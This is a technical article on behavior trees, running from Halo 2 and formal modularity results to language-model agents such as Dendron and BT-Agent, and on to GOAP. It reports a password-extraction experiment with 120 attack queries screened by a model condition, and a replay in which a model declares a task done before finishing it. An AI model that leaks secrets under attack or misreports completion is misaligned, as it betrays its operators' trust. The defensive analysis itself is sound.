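It is hard to determine who invented behavior trees because game developers shared many of the ideas in talks and blog posts. Ögren and Sprague count Isla's account of Halo 2 among the milestones. Bungie wanted the game's characters to be able to do many things, each at the right moment, so that players could guess what a character was trying to do.

Isla started from a diagram that a game designer might draw, with a few modes such as searching, fighting and fleeing, and arrows between them. He considered it useful for thinking about a character but far from ready to implement, because a programmer would still have to decide when to follow each arrow. The finished structure had about 50 behaviors, and its most important nodes had ten to twenty children each.

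In many games of the time, each child calculated a relevance score, and the child with the highest score ran. The previous winner got a bonus so that the character wouldn't flip between two behaviors. Isla found this workable for two or three children but almost impossible for twenty, because a designer had to adjust all the scores to produce one specific rule. Bungie replaced the scores with a priority list and a yes-or-no test for each child, and most parents ran the highest-priority child that passed. A higher-priority child could interrupt it at a later tick. This is close to a fallback node, but a fallback runs a child and moves on if it fails, while Halo 2 checked whether a child could run before running it.

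A fixed order caused a problem when priorities depended on the situation. A character should usually keep fighting rather than get into a nearby vehicle, but if the player is in the vehicle, the character should get in. Bungie's solution was the impulse, a small condition that points to a behavior elsewhere in the tree. The list then contained three entries:

1. Player in vehicle (an impulse that points to "enter vehicle")
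2. Fight
3. Enter vehicle

The behavior for entering a vehicle thus had two priorities, but the programmers wrote it only once. Whole subtrees could also appear in several places. Isla therefore calls the structure a directed acyclic graph, which is like a tree except that a node can have more than one parent. The refund agent reuses IssueRefund in the same way.

Shared parts also helped Bungie create different kinds of characters. Most of them had the same basic tree, and the programmers added behaviors for each type. The cowardly grunts got many extra reasons to retreat, and the marines got behaviors for coordinating with each other. Only the flood swarm, whose needs were very different, had an entirely separate tree.

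Some events were too rare to be worth checking for at every tick. When a leader died, the game added a flee impulse to the affected characters' behavior trees for one or two seconds. Bungie positioned the impulse so that more important behaviors went first. If the game had made characters flee directly, one might have run away while getting into the player's vehicle.

Memory was still a problem. If each of 100 characters had its own copy of about 60 behaviors, at 32 bytes each, the trees would take up about 192 kilobytes, which was a lot on the original Xbox. Bungie kept a single tree for all characters and gave each character storage only for the behaviors it was running, one at each of four levels. This reduced the total to about 25 kilobytes, but a behavior's data disappeared when the behavior ended. Some data has to last longer. The game needs the time of a character's last grenade throw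 to make it wait before throwing another, and it needs to record which enemies the character has searched for in vain. Bungie stored such data in variables and records outside the tree. Isla calls memory "a problem that is inherent to the tree structure", and later theoretical work supports him.

### What "optimally modular" means

Every subtree, like a single leaf, receives ticks and returns one of the same three values. A developer can therefore replace AskManager with a subtree that tries a second manager if the first is away, without changing the rest of the tree. People usually call behavior trees modular for this reason. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) defines the idea mathematically.

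A behavior tree can be redrawn as a graph of its leaves, with arrows showing where each result leads. In the refund agent, success leads from `LookUpOrder` to `AmountAtMost100?`, and failure leads from `AmountAtMost100?` to `ManagerApproved?`. The whole graph has six leaves and seven arrows. At every tick, the program starts at `LookUpOrder` and follows the arrows until a leaf returns a result that has no arrow.

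A group of leaves is a module if it meets two conditions:

- All arrows from outside the group enter it at the same leaf.
- If a result leads out of the group, it leads to the same place whichever leaf returned it.

AmountAtMost100? and the IssueRefund that follows it form a module because execution can enter only through the condition, and if either leaf fails, ManagerApproved? runs next. Biggar and colleagues proved that the modules of a behavior tree correspond exactly to its subtrees.

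They then measured complexity with a method from software testing, which counts the independent loops in a graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and adds one. The refund agent's graph has two loops, so its complexity is three. But collapsing each module into a single node leaves a straight line of nodes at every level, so each level has a complexity of one. The essential complexity is the highest complexity of any level. Biggar and colleagues proved that a controller in this class has an essential complexity of one if and only if it is equivalent to a behavior tree. Since one is the lowest possible value, Ögren and Sprague describe behavior trees as "optimally modular".

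The theorem is useful in practice because a developer can also verify a changed module without re-verifying everything around it. But it covers only controllers that start from the beginning at every tick, which excludes ordinary state machines. It also concerns how the parts connect, so a tree with badly chosen parts can still be hard to change. Biggar and colleagues elsewhere cite Anguelov, a writer on game AI, who complained that behavior trees were widely misused and that developers could hardly extend "monolithic trees" without breaking something.

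By definition, a module's failures all lead to the same place, which limits what a tree can express. Suppose the developer wants a claim above $100 to still lead to ManagerApproved? but a failed payment to lead to HandOver. Failures would then lead from the same pair of leaves to two different places, so the pair would no longer be a module. The developer can get around this by putting a copy of HandOver directly after each IssueRefund, in a fallback.

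### What a tree can't express without memory

Colledanchise and Ögren say that a behavior tree can describe anything a state machine can, and vice versa. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, showed that this is true only if the tree can use extra variables.

They treat a controller as a function f that takes the whole history of inputs and returns an action. The inputs are the facts that the controller can check at each tick. A tree without extra memory uses only the latest input:

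f(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) = r(xₙ)

Here xₙ is the current input, and r is a fixed rule that assigns an action to each input. If the same input occurs twice, the tree chooses the same action both times. A state machine can choose different actions because its current state depends on earlier inputs.

For example, suppose the refund agent should send the manager one reminder and then keep waiting. If nothing records that the agent has sent the reminder, the situation looks the same before and after. A tree without memory can therefore send no reminder or one at every tick, but not exactly one.

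The full hierarchy has three levels:

trees without memory ⊂ trees with memory nodes ⊂ trees with variables = state machines

A ⊂ B means that B can do everything A can, but not the reverse. Memory nodes are sequences and fallbacks that skip children that have already finished. When the whole node returns success or failure, it forgets which children finished and starts again from the left. Some decorators instead store a success permanently. Biggar and colleagues constructed a state machine with only three states that no combination of these nodes can reproduce, because the machine has to continue from where it was after an action finishes.

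A behavior tree with variables can do everything a state machine can. The designer numbers the states of the state machine and stores the current number in a variable. The tree then has one branch for each state, which checks the number, carries out the action and writes the next number. But this tree loses what made trees attractive, because the order of the branches no longer matters and no branch makes sense by itself. The drawing also doesn't show which states can follow each other. Biggar and colleagues conclude that in such cases the original state machine is easier to read.

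Most practical trees need some stored information, which does not always make them harder to understand. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) distinguishes between knowledge of how the world is now and memory of what happened before. Its authors advise designers to write conditions in the present tense. "The robot is holding the ball" is better than "the robot has grasped the ball", because the robot may have dropped it. Similarly, ManagerApproved? should check whether a valid approval is on file for this order. Anybody can look up the file, and an approval is removed from it when withdrawn.

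### Where trees become awkward

The same work gives a simple example of how hidden state gets into a tree. A robot should recharge when its battery is below 10% and otherwise do its job. It stops charging once the battery is just above 10%, so it soon has to start again. The designer can fix this by adding a variable called "recharging" that stays true until the battery is full, but then somebody who sees the robot with a half-full battery can no longer predict what it will do, and the tree doesn't show when the variable changes. Biggar and colleagues would instead put a small state machine above the tree, with one state for recharging and one for running the tree.

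A blackboard can hide more dangerous mistakes. Suppose a node in the refund agent reads the customer's comment that a manager has agreed, and sets the blackboard's approval entry to true. The diagram would still show a check before every large payment, but the agent would pay without a manager's approval. A developer checking whether the tree is safe therefore has to read the diagram and also find out which nodes can write to that entry.

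A tree without memory handles long procedures awkwardly because it starts from the beginning at every tick. Memory nodes skip finished steps, but they also stop checking whether those steps are still valid. Filippone and colleagues found that BehaviorTree.CPP uses nodes with memory by default, while PyTrees, another of the most widely used libraries, does not. A fallback with memory would break the refund agent because it would store the failures of the first two branches and tick only AskManager from then on. Since AskManager keeps returning running, the agent would wait forever, even after the manager had approved.

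The order of the children is part of the program too. If a developer swaps AmountAtMost100? and IssueRefund, the agent pays before checking the amount. If AskManager comes first in the fallback, even small claims go to a manager. Isla considered a behavior's position in the tree as important to the decision as its own condition. Using position this way keeps a tree compact, but moving a single node can change what the agent does without any error message.

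The most serious problem for the refund agent is that failure has two meanings. A condition returns failure when it doesn't hold, and an action returns failure when something goes wrong. If the payment system rejects a $60 refund, IssueRefund fails, the fallback tries its next branch, and the agent asks a manager to approve a claim that needs no approval. Filippone and colleagues give an example of a robot that should go into recovery when its thrust fails. If the recovery action fails too, the fallback continues with the normal mission as if the thrust were fine. They recommend checking the opposite condition before the alternative branch. The refund agent would then ask a manager only if the amount is above $100 and no approval is on file. A rejected payment would make the whole tree fail, so that the harness could call a person.

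### Trees and state machines compared

Filippone and colleagues described 11 robot missions in each of the four notations, including trees and state machines. The missions ranged from picking up a ball to delivering goods in a hospital. The comparison suggests that each structure makes different things easy:

| Need | Behavior tree | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to an event at any time | One condition near the root covers everything to its right | Every affected state needs a transition, though superstates reduce the number |
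| Separating errors from unmet conditions | Both return failure, so the designer has to add checks | Different results can have different transitions |
| Choosing when several conditions hold | The order of the children decides | The designer has to make sure that only one transition applies |
| Resuming interrupted work | Memory nodes help, but the tree reacts to fewer changes | The designer has to add history states and transitions back |
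| Waiting and time limits | The developer has to program them in leaves or decorators | The developer has to program them inside states |
| Following a run on the diagram | The reader has to work through the ticks | The reader can follow the transitions |

If claims, approvals and stock levels are likely to change often during the refund agent's run, a behavior tree saves the designer from writing many transitions. A state machine is easier to check if the procedure is a fixed series of stages and each kind of error needs a different response.

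The comparison is a careful expert judgment and did not measure how quickly or correctly people build agents. Filippone and colleagues asked 29 specialists to review it, and most agreed with the results, but these specialists had written the works the comparison was based on. Six of the 29 disagreed with the ratings for saving and resuming work. These ratings are indeed hard to reconcile with the text, because Filippone and colleagues give trees full marks but later write that none of the four notations can do this natively.

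The review also shows that immature software has become a weaker argument against behavior trees. In 2017, Colledanchise and Ögren considered behavior tree software far less mature than state machine software. In the 2026 survey, specialists generally described the main behavior tree libraries as mature and easy to use, while several found the state machine tools for robots difficult to set up.

Designers can also combine behavior trees with state machines. Filippone and colleagues suggest trees for whole tasks and state machines for individual skills or modes with clear transitions. Biggar and colleagues' robot does the reverse, using a state machine to determine when the tree runs. A store could use the same arrangement for refunds that take weeks. A state machine would track whether a case is open, waiting for a returned parcel or closed, and the tree would run only while the case is open.

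## Language models as parts of behavior trees

A developer can make a language model a leaf of a behavior tree or place it above the tree. As a leaf, the model supplies one answer or one piece of text each time the tree runs it. Above the tree, the model runs in its own loop and calls whole trees as tools, so it chooses which tree runs but not how that tree works.

In the refund agent, a language model at a leaf of the behavior tree could write the reply to the customer or judge whether a complaint describes damage. A model above the tree could instead call a tree named PayRefund, which would still require a manager's approval to pay $180.

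### Model leaves in Dendron

Dendron is Kelley's Python library for building language model agents from behavior trees. Kelley used it to build a chat agent, an agent that inspects infrastructure through a camera, and an agent that has to keep a password secret. The library offers two kinds of model leaf:

- A model action node takes a prompt, has the model continue it and stores the resulting text for other nodes to use.
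- A model condition node gives the model a question and a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no". It compares the probabilities the model assigns to these answers and returns success or failure.

The model doesn't have to write anything for the condition node to work. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can calculate how likely the model is to give a certain answer. For an answer a that consists of the tokens t₁ to t_m and follows a prompt x, the probability is

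P(a | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(t_m | x, t₁, …, t_{m−1})

Suppose a condition called DescribesDamage? asks whether a customer's message reports damage in transit. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3, the node returns success because "yes" is more probable. The remaining 0.1 belongs to all other continuations, such as "It depends", which the tree could not use. Comparing the two probabilities always produces a usable result, but it can be wrong. The 0.6 is the probability that the model answers "yes", not the probability that the parcel arrived damaged.

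Another method is to let the model write freely and search its reply for a pattern. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a condition node that does this. In one test, the model only had to count up from zero, and the node succeeded when the reply was 4. The node "worked okay", but the model, a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, had trouble giving meaningful results. The developers soon switched to paid online models that also accept images.

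*From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) uses such an image model for the conditions in a robot's tree, which a language model also writes. After each action, the image model compares pictures taken just before and after it and gives a yes-or-no verdict, for example on whether a strawberry is in the blender. If it is "no", the tree repeats the action, up to three attempts in all, and then a fallback informs the staff. A mistaken "yes" is worse than a mistaken "no" because the robot continues without the strawberry, rather than making an unnecessary attempt or calling the staff.

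All these conditions are slow compared with ordinary code, and a condition can't return running. While the model generates its answer, the tick waits and the tree can't check anything else. A designer can avoid this by moving the model call into an action node, which returns running until the answer arrives and then stores it on the blackboard. An ordinary condition can read the stored answer at every tick. The designer also has to choose when the answer expires, for example when the customer sends another message.

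### The password experiment

Kelley used a password agent to test whether a model condition can enforce a rule that the model did not learn in training. The agent has a password that it must not reveal. Kelley built versions of the agent on six small open models and sent them 120 attack queries.

With the model alone, the agents defended the password against 23% to 80% of the attacks, depending on the model. Kelley then added a model condition that screened each query before the agent could answer. The rates rose to between 95.8% and 100%, so at most five of the 120 attacks succeeded. When a different model did the screening, one agent's rate fell to 55.8%, and 53 attacks succeeded. The tree ensured that each query was screened, but it depended on the screening model to recognize an attack.

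The high rates may also have meant blocking many harmless queries. One of the models separated attacks from harmless queries barely better than chance, yet its agent defended against all 120 attacks. A screen that inaccurate can catch nearly every attack only if it also blocks nearly every harmless query. Some of the perfect score may have come from the answering model's own refusals, but no model stopped more than 80% of the attacks alone, so the screen probably contributed.

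All 120 queries in the test of the complete agent were attacks, so the test didn't measure how often it refused harmless ones. An agent that refused to answer anything would also have scored 100%. The experiment is good evidence that screening can stop attacks, but not that the screened agent remained useful. An online store would need to know both before putting such a condition in front of its refund agent.

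*SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026) measured both kinds of error in a related test. A small model chose from lists of options that included "abstain". It correctly abstained in 28 of the 30 cases where no other option was valid, but it chose the valid option in only 17 of the 30 cases that had one. The program scored the options in these runs, which gave 45 correct answers out of 60. When the model wrote its answer freely instead, it got 51 right.

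### Offering only the options that fit the current step

A behavior tree can also help a language model at one of its leaves by limiting the model's options. In Wake and Wagle's main experiment, a simulated robot puts milk, bread, cereal and a can of cola into separate bins. For each object, a tree goes through acquire, transport and deposit stages. At each stage, the model chooses the object or destination and a skill, such as a direct or angled grasp. A separate program carries out the choice, and the tree advances only after checking in the simulator that the step has worked.

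The program scores each option c by the average logarithm of its token probabilities:

s(c) = (1/m) × [log P(t₁ | x) + … + log P(t_m | x, t₁, …, t_{m−1})]

The program takes the average because longer labels would otherwise tend to lose because of their length. It also processes the shared description of the situation only once and reuses the result for every option. A decision took 128 milliseconds on average, compared with 625 milliseconds when the model generated an answer token by token from the same options. This is still slow for a game character, but much more practical for a model condition than a call that takes several seconds.

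Wake and Wagle tested a model with 3 billion parameters on two lists of options. The short list contained only the options that fitted the current stage, while the full list always contained all five skills, four objects and four destinations. On 120 saved decisions, the model chose correctly 113 times with the short list and 90 times with the full one.

The difference was larger in complete runs. The robot finished 18 of 30 runs with the short list and none with the full list. With the full list, the model kept choosing to pick something up again after the robot had already picked up an object. The harness rejected all 90 of these choices without correcting them, so the robot never got to the bins. Rejecting a bad action prevents harm, but the agent still fails if it keeps proposing the same action.

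A slightly larger and newer model showed the same pattern, completing 8 of 10 runs with the short list and none with the full one. This is strong evidence that small models benefit from seeing fewer options, but the benefit doesn't depend on a behavior tree. Wake and Wagle point out that hiding unsuitable options from the full list would have had the same effect. A state machine could also hide them by offering different tools in different states.

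The scoring method was also sensitive to the order of the options. Across the seven orders that Wake and Wagle tried, it made between 90 and 113 correct choices out of 120 with the short list, and between 14 and 90 with the full list. The short list did better in every order. But the main results came from the order that was best for both lists, and Wake and Wagle tested complete runs only in that order.

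To test what the tree's checks contribute when the model's preferences stay the same, they also saved the model's scores from 15 moments in a block-stacking task and replayed them under different rules. When the program offered actions from every stage, the model's top choice in 10 of the 15 cases was to declare the task done before grasping or placing the block. When the program offered only the right actions but relied on the model's separate report that it had finished, the task ended too early in the same 10 cases. Neither error occurred when the program offered only the right actions and did not rely on the model's report.

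This replay isolates the effect of the rules better than comparing whole agents would, but 15 moments from one task can't show how often such errors occur in general. In complete runs of the stacking task, the robot succeeded in all ten attempts with the tree and in none without it.

The tree helped much less when the difficulty was physical. On a task that involved driving to five places in a kitchen, the robot completed one of ten runs with the tree and none without it. The other nine runs with the tree failed because the navigation software could not plan a route to the first place.

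### A model that calls behavior trees as skills

In the systems above, the tree fixes the order of the stages. Hübel, Lilja and colleagues leave that order to the model. In *BT-Agent* (2026), they describe a robot agent whose skills are behavior trees written in advance. The model chooses which skill to use next, and the trees control how the robot carries it out. The agent works in a ReAct loop with additional checks:

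1. The model reads the task, a summary of earlier steps and the results of previous skills.
2. It selects a skill and its arguments, for example to navigate to a certain viewpoint.
3. The program checks the skill's preconditions. The robot can't navigate to an object, for example, unless it knows the object's location.
4. A supervising behavior tree starts the skill. The skill's own tree checks its guards at every tick.
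5. When the skill succeeds or fails, the model receives the result, including the reason for a failure if one is available, and chooses again.

In simplified form, a skill for navigation could look like this:

```
Sequence
├─ NotCancelled?
├─ WithinTimeLimit?
├─ PositionKnown?
└─ MoveToViewpoint
```

If the robot loses track of its position while walking, PositionKnown? fails at the next tick, and the program sends the motor controller a stop request. The model can't turn off these guards through a skill's arguments.

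Skills that only gather information remain available when the program blocks physical actions. If the battery is too low for movement, the model can still look something up or explain the problem to the user. Without such skills, strict guards could leave the agent with nothing useful to do.

The supervisor submits the task when the model reports that it has finished, and the guards don't check whether the whole task is complete. In Wake and Wagle's system, a separate check of the simulator had to confirm the result. BT-Agent can accept more varied tasks because nobody has to write a success condition for each one, but it relies on the model's output to decide when to stop.

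### Results on 161 tasks

Hübel and colleagues tested BT-Agent on 161 tasks in which a robot had to find, photograph or inspect objects, operate buttons, or report that something was missing. A text program simulated the robot and its surroundings. In one task, the robot had to press three colored panels in the right order to open a safe and then photograph the medication inside.

Hübel and colleagues compared BT-Agent with a ReAct agent and with Act, a simpler agent that picks each skill without writing down its reasoning. They used versions of the open model Qwen3.5 with 4, 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters, all small enough to be relevant to robots that must work offline.

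With the 4-billion-parameter model, BT-Agent completed 51.6% of the tasks and ReAct completed 41.4%. With the 9-billion-parameter model, they completed 54.7% and 49.7%. At 27 billion parameters, both completed 62.9%, and Act completed 62.5%. With the largest model, BT-Agent completed 67.7% and Act 62.1%. An agent that wrote Python programs instead of choosing one skill at a time did worst at every size, although it improved from 1.7% with the smallest model to 43.1% with the largest.

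The 10-point lead at 4 billion parameters is less impressive than it looks. Hübel and colleagues had used 50 of the 161 tasks to develop the prompts and the harness. On those tasks, BT-Agent beat ReAct by 70.7% to 40.0%. On the other 111, which took place in a home that had played no part in development, it led by only 42.9% to 42.0%. The lead on new tasks was larger for the 9- and 122-billion-parameter models:

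| Model size | New home, ReAct | New home, BT-Agent | All tasks with faults, ReAct | All tasks with faults, BT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 42.0% | 42.9% | 34.8% | 42.2% |
| 9 billion | 44.7% | 49.5% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| 27 billion | 56.2% | 58.0% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| 122 billion | 59.5% | 63.1% | 55.3% | 59.2% |

For the columns on the right, the simulation introduced faults into all 161 tasks. A route might be blocked, or the robot might stop short of a button. Some faults came with an error message. In others, the robot reported success without carrying out the model's instruction, so the model had to check the result.

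With faults, BT-Agent did best at every model size, and it led ReAct by almost 2 points at 27 billion parameters, where the two had tied without faults. In one breakfast task, both agents found their route blocked. BT-Agent went to another viewpoint and finished the task, while ReAct tried the blocked route again and later kept retrying a failed photograph until it ran out of steps. With the smallest model, however, faults lowered BT-Agent's success rate by 9.4 points and ReAct's by 6.6, so BT-Agent still led only because it had started further ahead.

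BT-Agent also avoided some very long runs. With the smallest model, 1% of runs were longer than 36,100 tokens for ReAct and 20,900 for BT-Agent. At 27 billion parameters, ReAct matched BT-Agent's success rate with fewer tokens, so the added structure gave no advantage on ordinary tasks.

### What produced the gains

All the agents used the same skills and execution checks, so the success rates compare ways for the model to receive information and express its choices, not the value of the guards. Hübel and colleagues changed one part of that design at a time to find out which parts mattered.

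The most useful part of BT-Agent was the structured tool call, in which the model fills in named fields for a skill and its arguments. When Hübel and colleagues replaced it with commands written as text, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 58.0% to 44.3%. ReAct, which also writes its commands as text, scored 49.7% in the main comparison. The altered BT-Agent also scored below ReAct with the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models. Much of BT-Agent's lead in the benchmark therefore seems to come from its structured tool calls, which a developer could add to a ReAct agent without using behavior trees.

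Detailed failure messages helped less, but they are more closely related to behavior trees, because the program can often tell from the failed guard or leaf what went wrong and pass that to the model without another model call. Success fell by 2 to 6 points when the model received only the skill's name and status. Removing special guidance for taking photographs had little effect.

The full agent scored 58.0% with the 9-billion-parameter model in the fresh runs for this test but 54.7% in the main comparison, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between two designs may mean little.

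Hübel and colleagues also compared agents that choose one action at a time, such as BT-Agent, with agents that write programs for a robot arm. In a wiping task, the arm had to follow a regular path that required 101 calls. With the largest model in this comparison, at 27 billion parameters, the program-writing agent finished 14 of 20 attempts because a short loop could produce the whole path. BT-Agent finished none in the time available. In a task that involved restacking three cubes, the right action depended on the cubes' order. BT-Agent finished 15 of 20 attempts, and the program-writing agent finished 4.

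The skills in these two tasks were ordinary function calls rather than behavior trees, so the results are evidence about how often a model should make a decision, not about trees. A designer could combine the two approaches by writing the whole wiping loop as one skill that the model calls once.

The text simulation also made the tasks easier than they would be for a physical robot. Hübel and colleagues repeated 39 tasks in a simulator with camera images and movement, using the 9-billion-parameter model and four agent designs. Of 293 attempts that had succeeded in text, 168 (57.3%) also succeeded in the simulator. In one task, two visual skills gave conflicting results on whether a wallet was visible in the same image, and the agent repeatedly failed to photograph it. The designs still ranked in the same order, so the text results are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how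 often a robot will succeed.

### Stopping a robot before the model responds

The better evidence for the guards comes from experiments with a real four-legged robot. Hübel and colleagues ran the whole system on the robot's own computer with the 9-billion-parameter model. The system completed 11 of 15 attempts at five tasks, such as finding a screwdriver that was missing from its map. In one task, it found the right display but misread the small clock faces and reported the wrong time, an error that a guard for safe movement could not catch.

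Hübel and colleagues then interrupted the robot nine times while it was moving, three times each with an operator's command, an artificial timeout and a simulated battery level of 5%. The commanded speed reached zero a median of 19 milliseconds after the local program accepted the interruption, but the robot itself took longer to stop. After the operator's commands and the timeouts, the model's next action followed only after 3.2 to 3.9 seconds.

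A robot walking at one meter per second covers about 2 centimeters in 19 milliseconds and more than 3 meters in 3.2 seconds. If it had to wait for its language model before stopping, it could easily walk into something. Nine trials are too few to establish how reliable the mechanism is, but they show why the guards should run separately from the model.

The guards also influenced what the model did next. When it tried to press a button without first surveying its surroundings, the program rejected the action, so the model surveyed them and tried again. At a simulated battery level of 9%, the program would not start navigation, and the model reported the problem and gave up the task. At 5%, the program made the robot stop and sit down, and the model did not try to move it again.

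The same division would help in software, even though nothing there has to stop within milliseconds. If a manager withdraws an approval while PayRefund is still preparing the payment, a guard inside the skill can detect the withdrawal, but a check that runs only when the model calls the skill would miss it.

### Turning a person's commands into tree nodes

BT-Agent's model chooses a series of skills for one task. Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, give the model the smaller role of turning a person's commands into robot behaviors. GPT-4o reads the command and a description of the available tools, then activates the matching behavior or node in a behavior tree. The system is meant to accept speech as well as text, but all the tests, on a small drone or a four-legged robot, used typed commands.

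The model also takes the robot's status into account. If somebody asks the drone to flip, it should do so if it is flying with enough battery, but if it is on the ground, the system should refuse and explain why. For a command such as "Track the person with a phone", the model identifies the right person among those the vision software has detected, and a tracking program then controls the drone's movement. If nobody matches, the drone searches for about five seconds and then stops.

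Chekam and colleagues tested 20 combinations of command, situation and robot, ten times each, and reported an average success rate of about 94%. This figure is the mean of separate scores for understanding the command, passing it to the right behavior and carrying it out, so it can be higher than the share of commands that worked from start to finish. For example, when they asked the robots to turn for a certain number of seconds, the model understood 70% of the commands, the system passed all of them on correctly and the robots carried out 70%, which gave a combined score of 80%.

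Many of the less successful commands omitted a detail, such as the speed of a movement or the direction of a flip. The model sometimes replied with a question about the missing detail and sometimes filled in a default. A behavior tree can check that a direction is present before it starts a flip, but it can't determine which direction the person meant.

The model usually took between 2 and 6 seconds to interpret a command, and sometimes longer when its answer was long. That is acceptable for starting a task but not for steering a drone around a person. The system also lets the model call some robot commands, such as taking off and landing, directly as tools. Guards in the tree have no effect on commands that bypass it, so a developer who relies on the tree for safety has to route such commands through it or give them their own checks.

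### Choosing between model leaves and model-called skills

Leaf nodes that call a language model suit tasks whose steps the designer already knows. In the refund agent's tree, a model would only interpret messages and write the reply. Anyone who reads the tree can see when the agent calls the model and what happens after each answer. The model can still give a wrong answer, but it can't skip a step or add a new one.

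A model that calls trees as skills is more practical when the order of the steps varies too much to write down. A customer might want to return one item, ask about another and change the address for a third. The model could call the skills in whatever order the conversation requires, and each skill would still enforce its own limits. If the developer adds a skill for sending replacements, the model can use it immediately, whereas in a tree with model leaves the developer would first have to find the right place for it. The disadvantage is that no diagram of the whole procedure exists, so a developer can check each skill in advance but not every order in which the model might use them.

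An agent can also use a language model both above its behavior trees and inside them. BT-Agent uses the same model to choose skills and within its visual skills. This can be efficient on a small computer, but a weakness in the model can then affect both the choice of an action and the check of its result.

Some rules concern the order in which skills run. For example, the store may want the agent to confirm a refund to the customer only after the payment has gone through. In a tree with model leaves, the designer can put the payment before the reply in a sequence. When the model calls the skills, the reply needs a precondition that checks the payment record, much as BT-Agent's robot has to survey its surroundings before it can press a button. The designer states what each skill requires and leaves the model to find an order that meets all the requirements.

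## How goal-oriented action planning works

In goal-oriented action planning (GOAP), a search algorithm finds an order of actions that meets all the requirements. Jeff Orkin, a programmer at Monolith Productions, introduced the method in the 2005 shooter F.E.A.R. Other studios later used it in games such as Rise of the Tomb Raider and Assassin's Creed Odyssey, and agent frameworks such as Embabel now use it to arrange calls to language models.

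### A state machine inside every goal

In Monolith's earlier game No One Lives Forever 2, a typical character had about 25 goals, such as Work, Patrol and Chase, and the most relevant one controlled its behavior. *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (Orkin, 2003) explains that each goal contained its own fixed series of steps and branches. When the designers wanted characters to turn on the lights in dark rooms, or to use a security keypad before opening a door, the programmers had to revise every goal.

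Exceptions for a single type of character caused similar trouble. The game had out-of-shape policemen who stopped every few seconds to catch their breath, so the state machine for Chase needed a branch that checked whether the character was out of breath. No other character used that branch. In *Three States and a Plan* (2006), Orkin writes that these machines became so bloated over two years that they threatened the project's stability.

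The goals also didn't share information. Only the Work goal recorded that a character was sitting at a desk. If the player shot him, the character finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and then fell to the floor, because each goal had to return him to a standard position before another could start.

Monolith had one AI programmer for F.E.A.R. and wanted more complex behavior. Orkin writes that state machines could have produced each behavior in the game without a planner, but that the combinations of behaviors had become unmanageable.

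### Goals, preconditions and effects

Orkin based the new system on STRIPS, a planner that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1970. STRIPS describes a situation as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which are the changes the planner assumes the action will make. A goal lists the facts that should be true at the end but not the steps that lead there.

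In one of Orkin's examples, a hungry character called Alma can order a pizza if she has the phone number, or bake a pie if she has a recipe. Either action has the effect that she is no longer hungry. If she has neither, no plan exists. If ordering a pizza also requires money, the planner can put a trip to the bank before the call. The designer doesn't have to connect the two actions, because the effect of the first meets a requirement of the second.

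Orkin made four changes to turn this into a planner for a game:

- **Action costs.** In STRIPS, any plan that reaches the goal will do. Orkin gave each action a cost so that the planner could prefer one plan to another. If ordering a pizza costs 2 and baking a pie costs 8, Alma bakes only when she can't order.
- **A fixed array for the world state.** STRIPS keeps one list of facts that an action deletes and another of facts that it adds. Orkin replaced these lists with an array that has one slot for each variable, so a new value simply overwrites the old one.
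- **Procedural preconditions.** An action can also have a function that checks something outside the array. A soldier in danger runs away only if a search finds a safe path, and otherwise crouches where he is. Keeping the array up to date on every possible escape path would take too much computing time.
- **Procedural effects.** The planner treats effects as immediate, but walking to a door takes time. Each action therefore has code that carries it out in the game.

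The world state was small. In *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games*, Orkin (2005) lists 17 variables, such as WeaponLoaded and TargetIsDead, and 36 actions. An early prototype also accepted conditions about several characters, such as Bob being at one position and Joe at another, but was too slow. In the final version, every variable described the situation from the character's own point of view.

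If the precondition WeaponLoaded is false, the planner can add Reload to make it true. But if the function for a procedural precondition returns false, the planner drops the action and never looks for a way to change the result. A designer therefore has to choose which obstacles the planner may try to remove.

With these changes, a plan has an exact definition. Let s₀ be the current world state, and let each action a have preconditions pre(a), effects eff(a) and a cost c(a). A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ is a valid plan if three things hold:

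- pre(aᵢ) is true in sᵢ₋₁ for every action in the sequence.
- sᵢ is a copy of sᵢ₋₁ in which the effects of aᵢ have replaced the old values.
- The goal is true in sₙ.

The plan's total cost is c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ). Only s₀ comes from observing the game. The planner predicts the later states from the effects the designer wrote.

### How A* finds the cheapest plan

Games commonly use the A* algorithm to find the shortest route across a map. The algorithm works on any set of points joined by weighted connections. The points on a map are places, while in GOAP they are world states and each connection is an action that changes one state into another.

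A* keeps a collection of partial plans and always extends the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the actions in partial plan n, and h(n) estimates the remaining cost. Orkin's estimate is the number of conditions the partial plan doesn't yet meet.

The search can start from the goal and work backward, which usually avoids many irrelevant actions. Suppose an unarmed character wants to use a mounted laser to kill an enemy, but the generator that powers the laser is off. A forward search tries actions until one sequence happens to include turning on the generator. A backward search starts with the laser, finds that it needs power, and looks for an action that supplies it.

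Monolith used action costs to make soldiers look sensible. A soldier with a loaded weapon can reach the goal KillEnemy with the single action Attack. If every action has a cost of 1, this plan has the lowest total cost, so the soldier shoots from wherever he is standing. Monolith raised the cost of Attack to 5. Going to cover and firing from there has a total cost of only 2, so the soldier now takes cover first and attacks in the open only if no cover is available.

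A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan only if h never exceeds the true remaining cost. Counting unmet conditions meets this requirement if every action costs at least 1 and fixes at most one condition. If an action costs 1 and fixes two conditions, h can be 2 when the true cost is 1, and the planner may then return a higher-cost plan. *Topological Planning with Post-unique and Unary Actions* (Prévost, Cardon and colleagues, 2023) reports that almost all actions in F.E.A.R. had only one effect.

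### The refund agent as a planner

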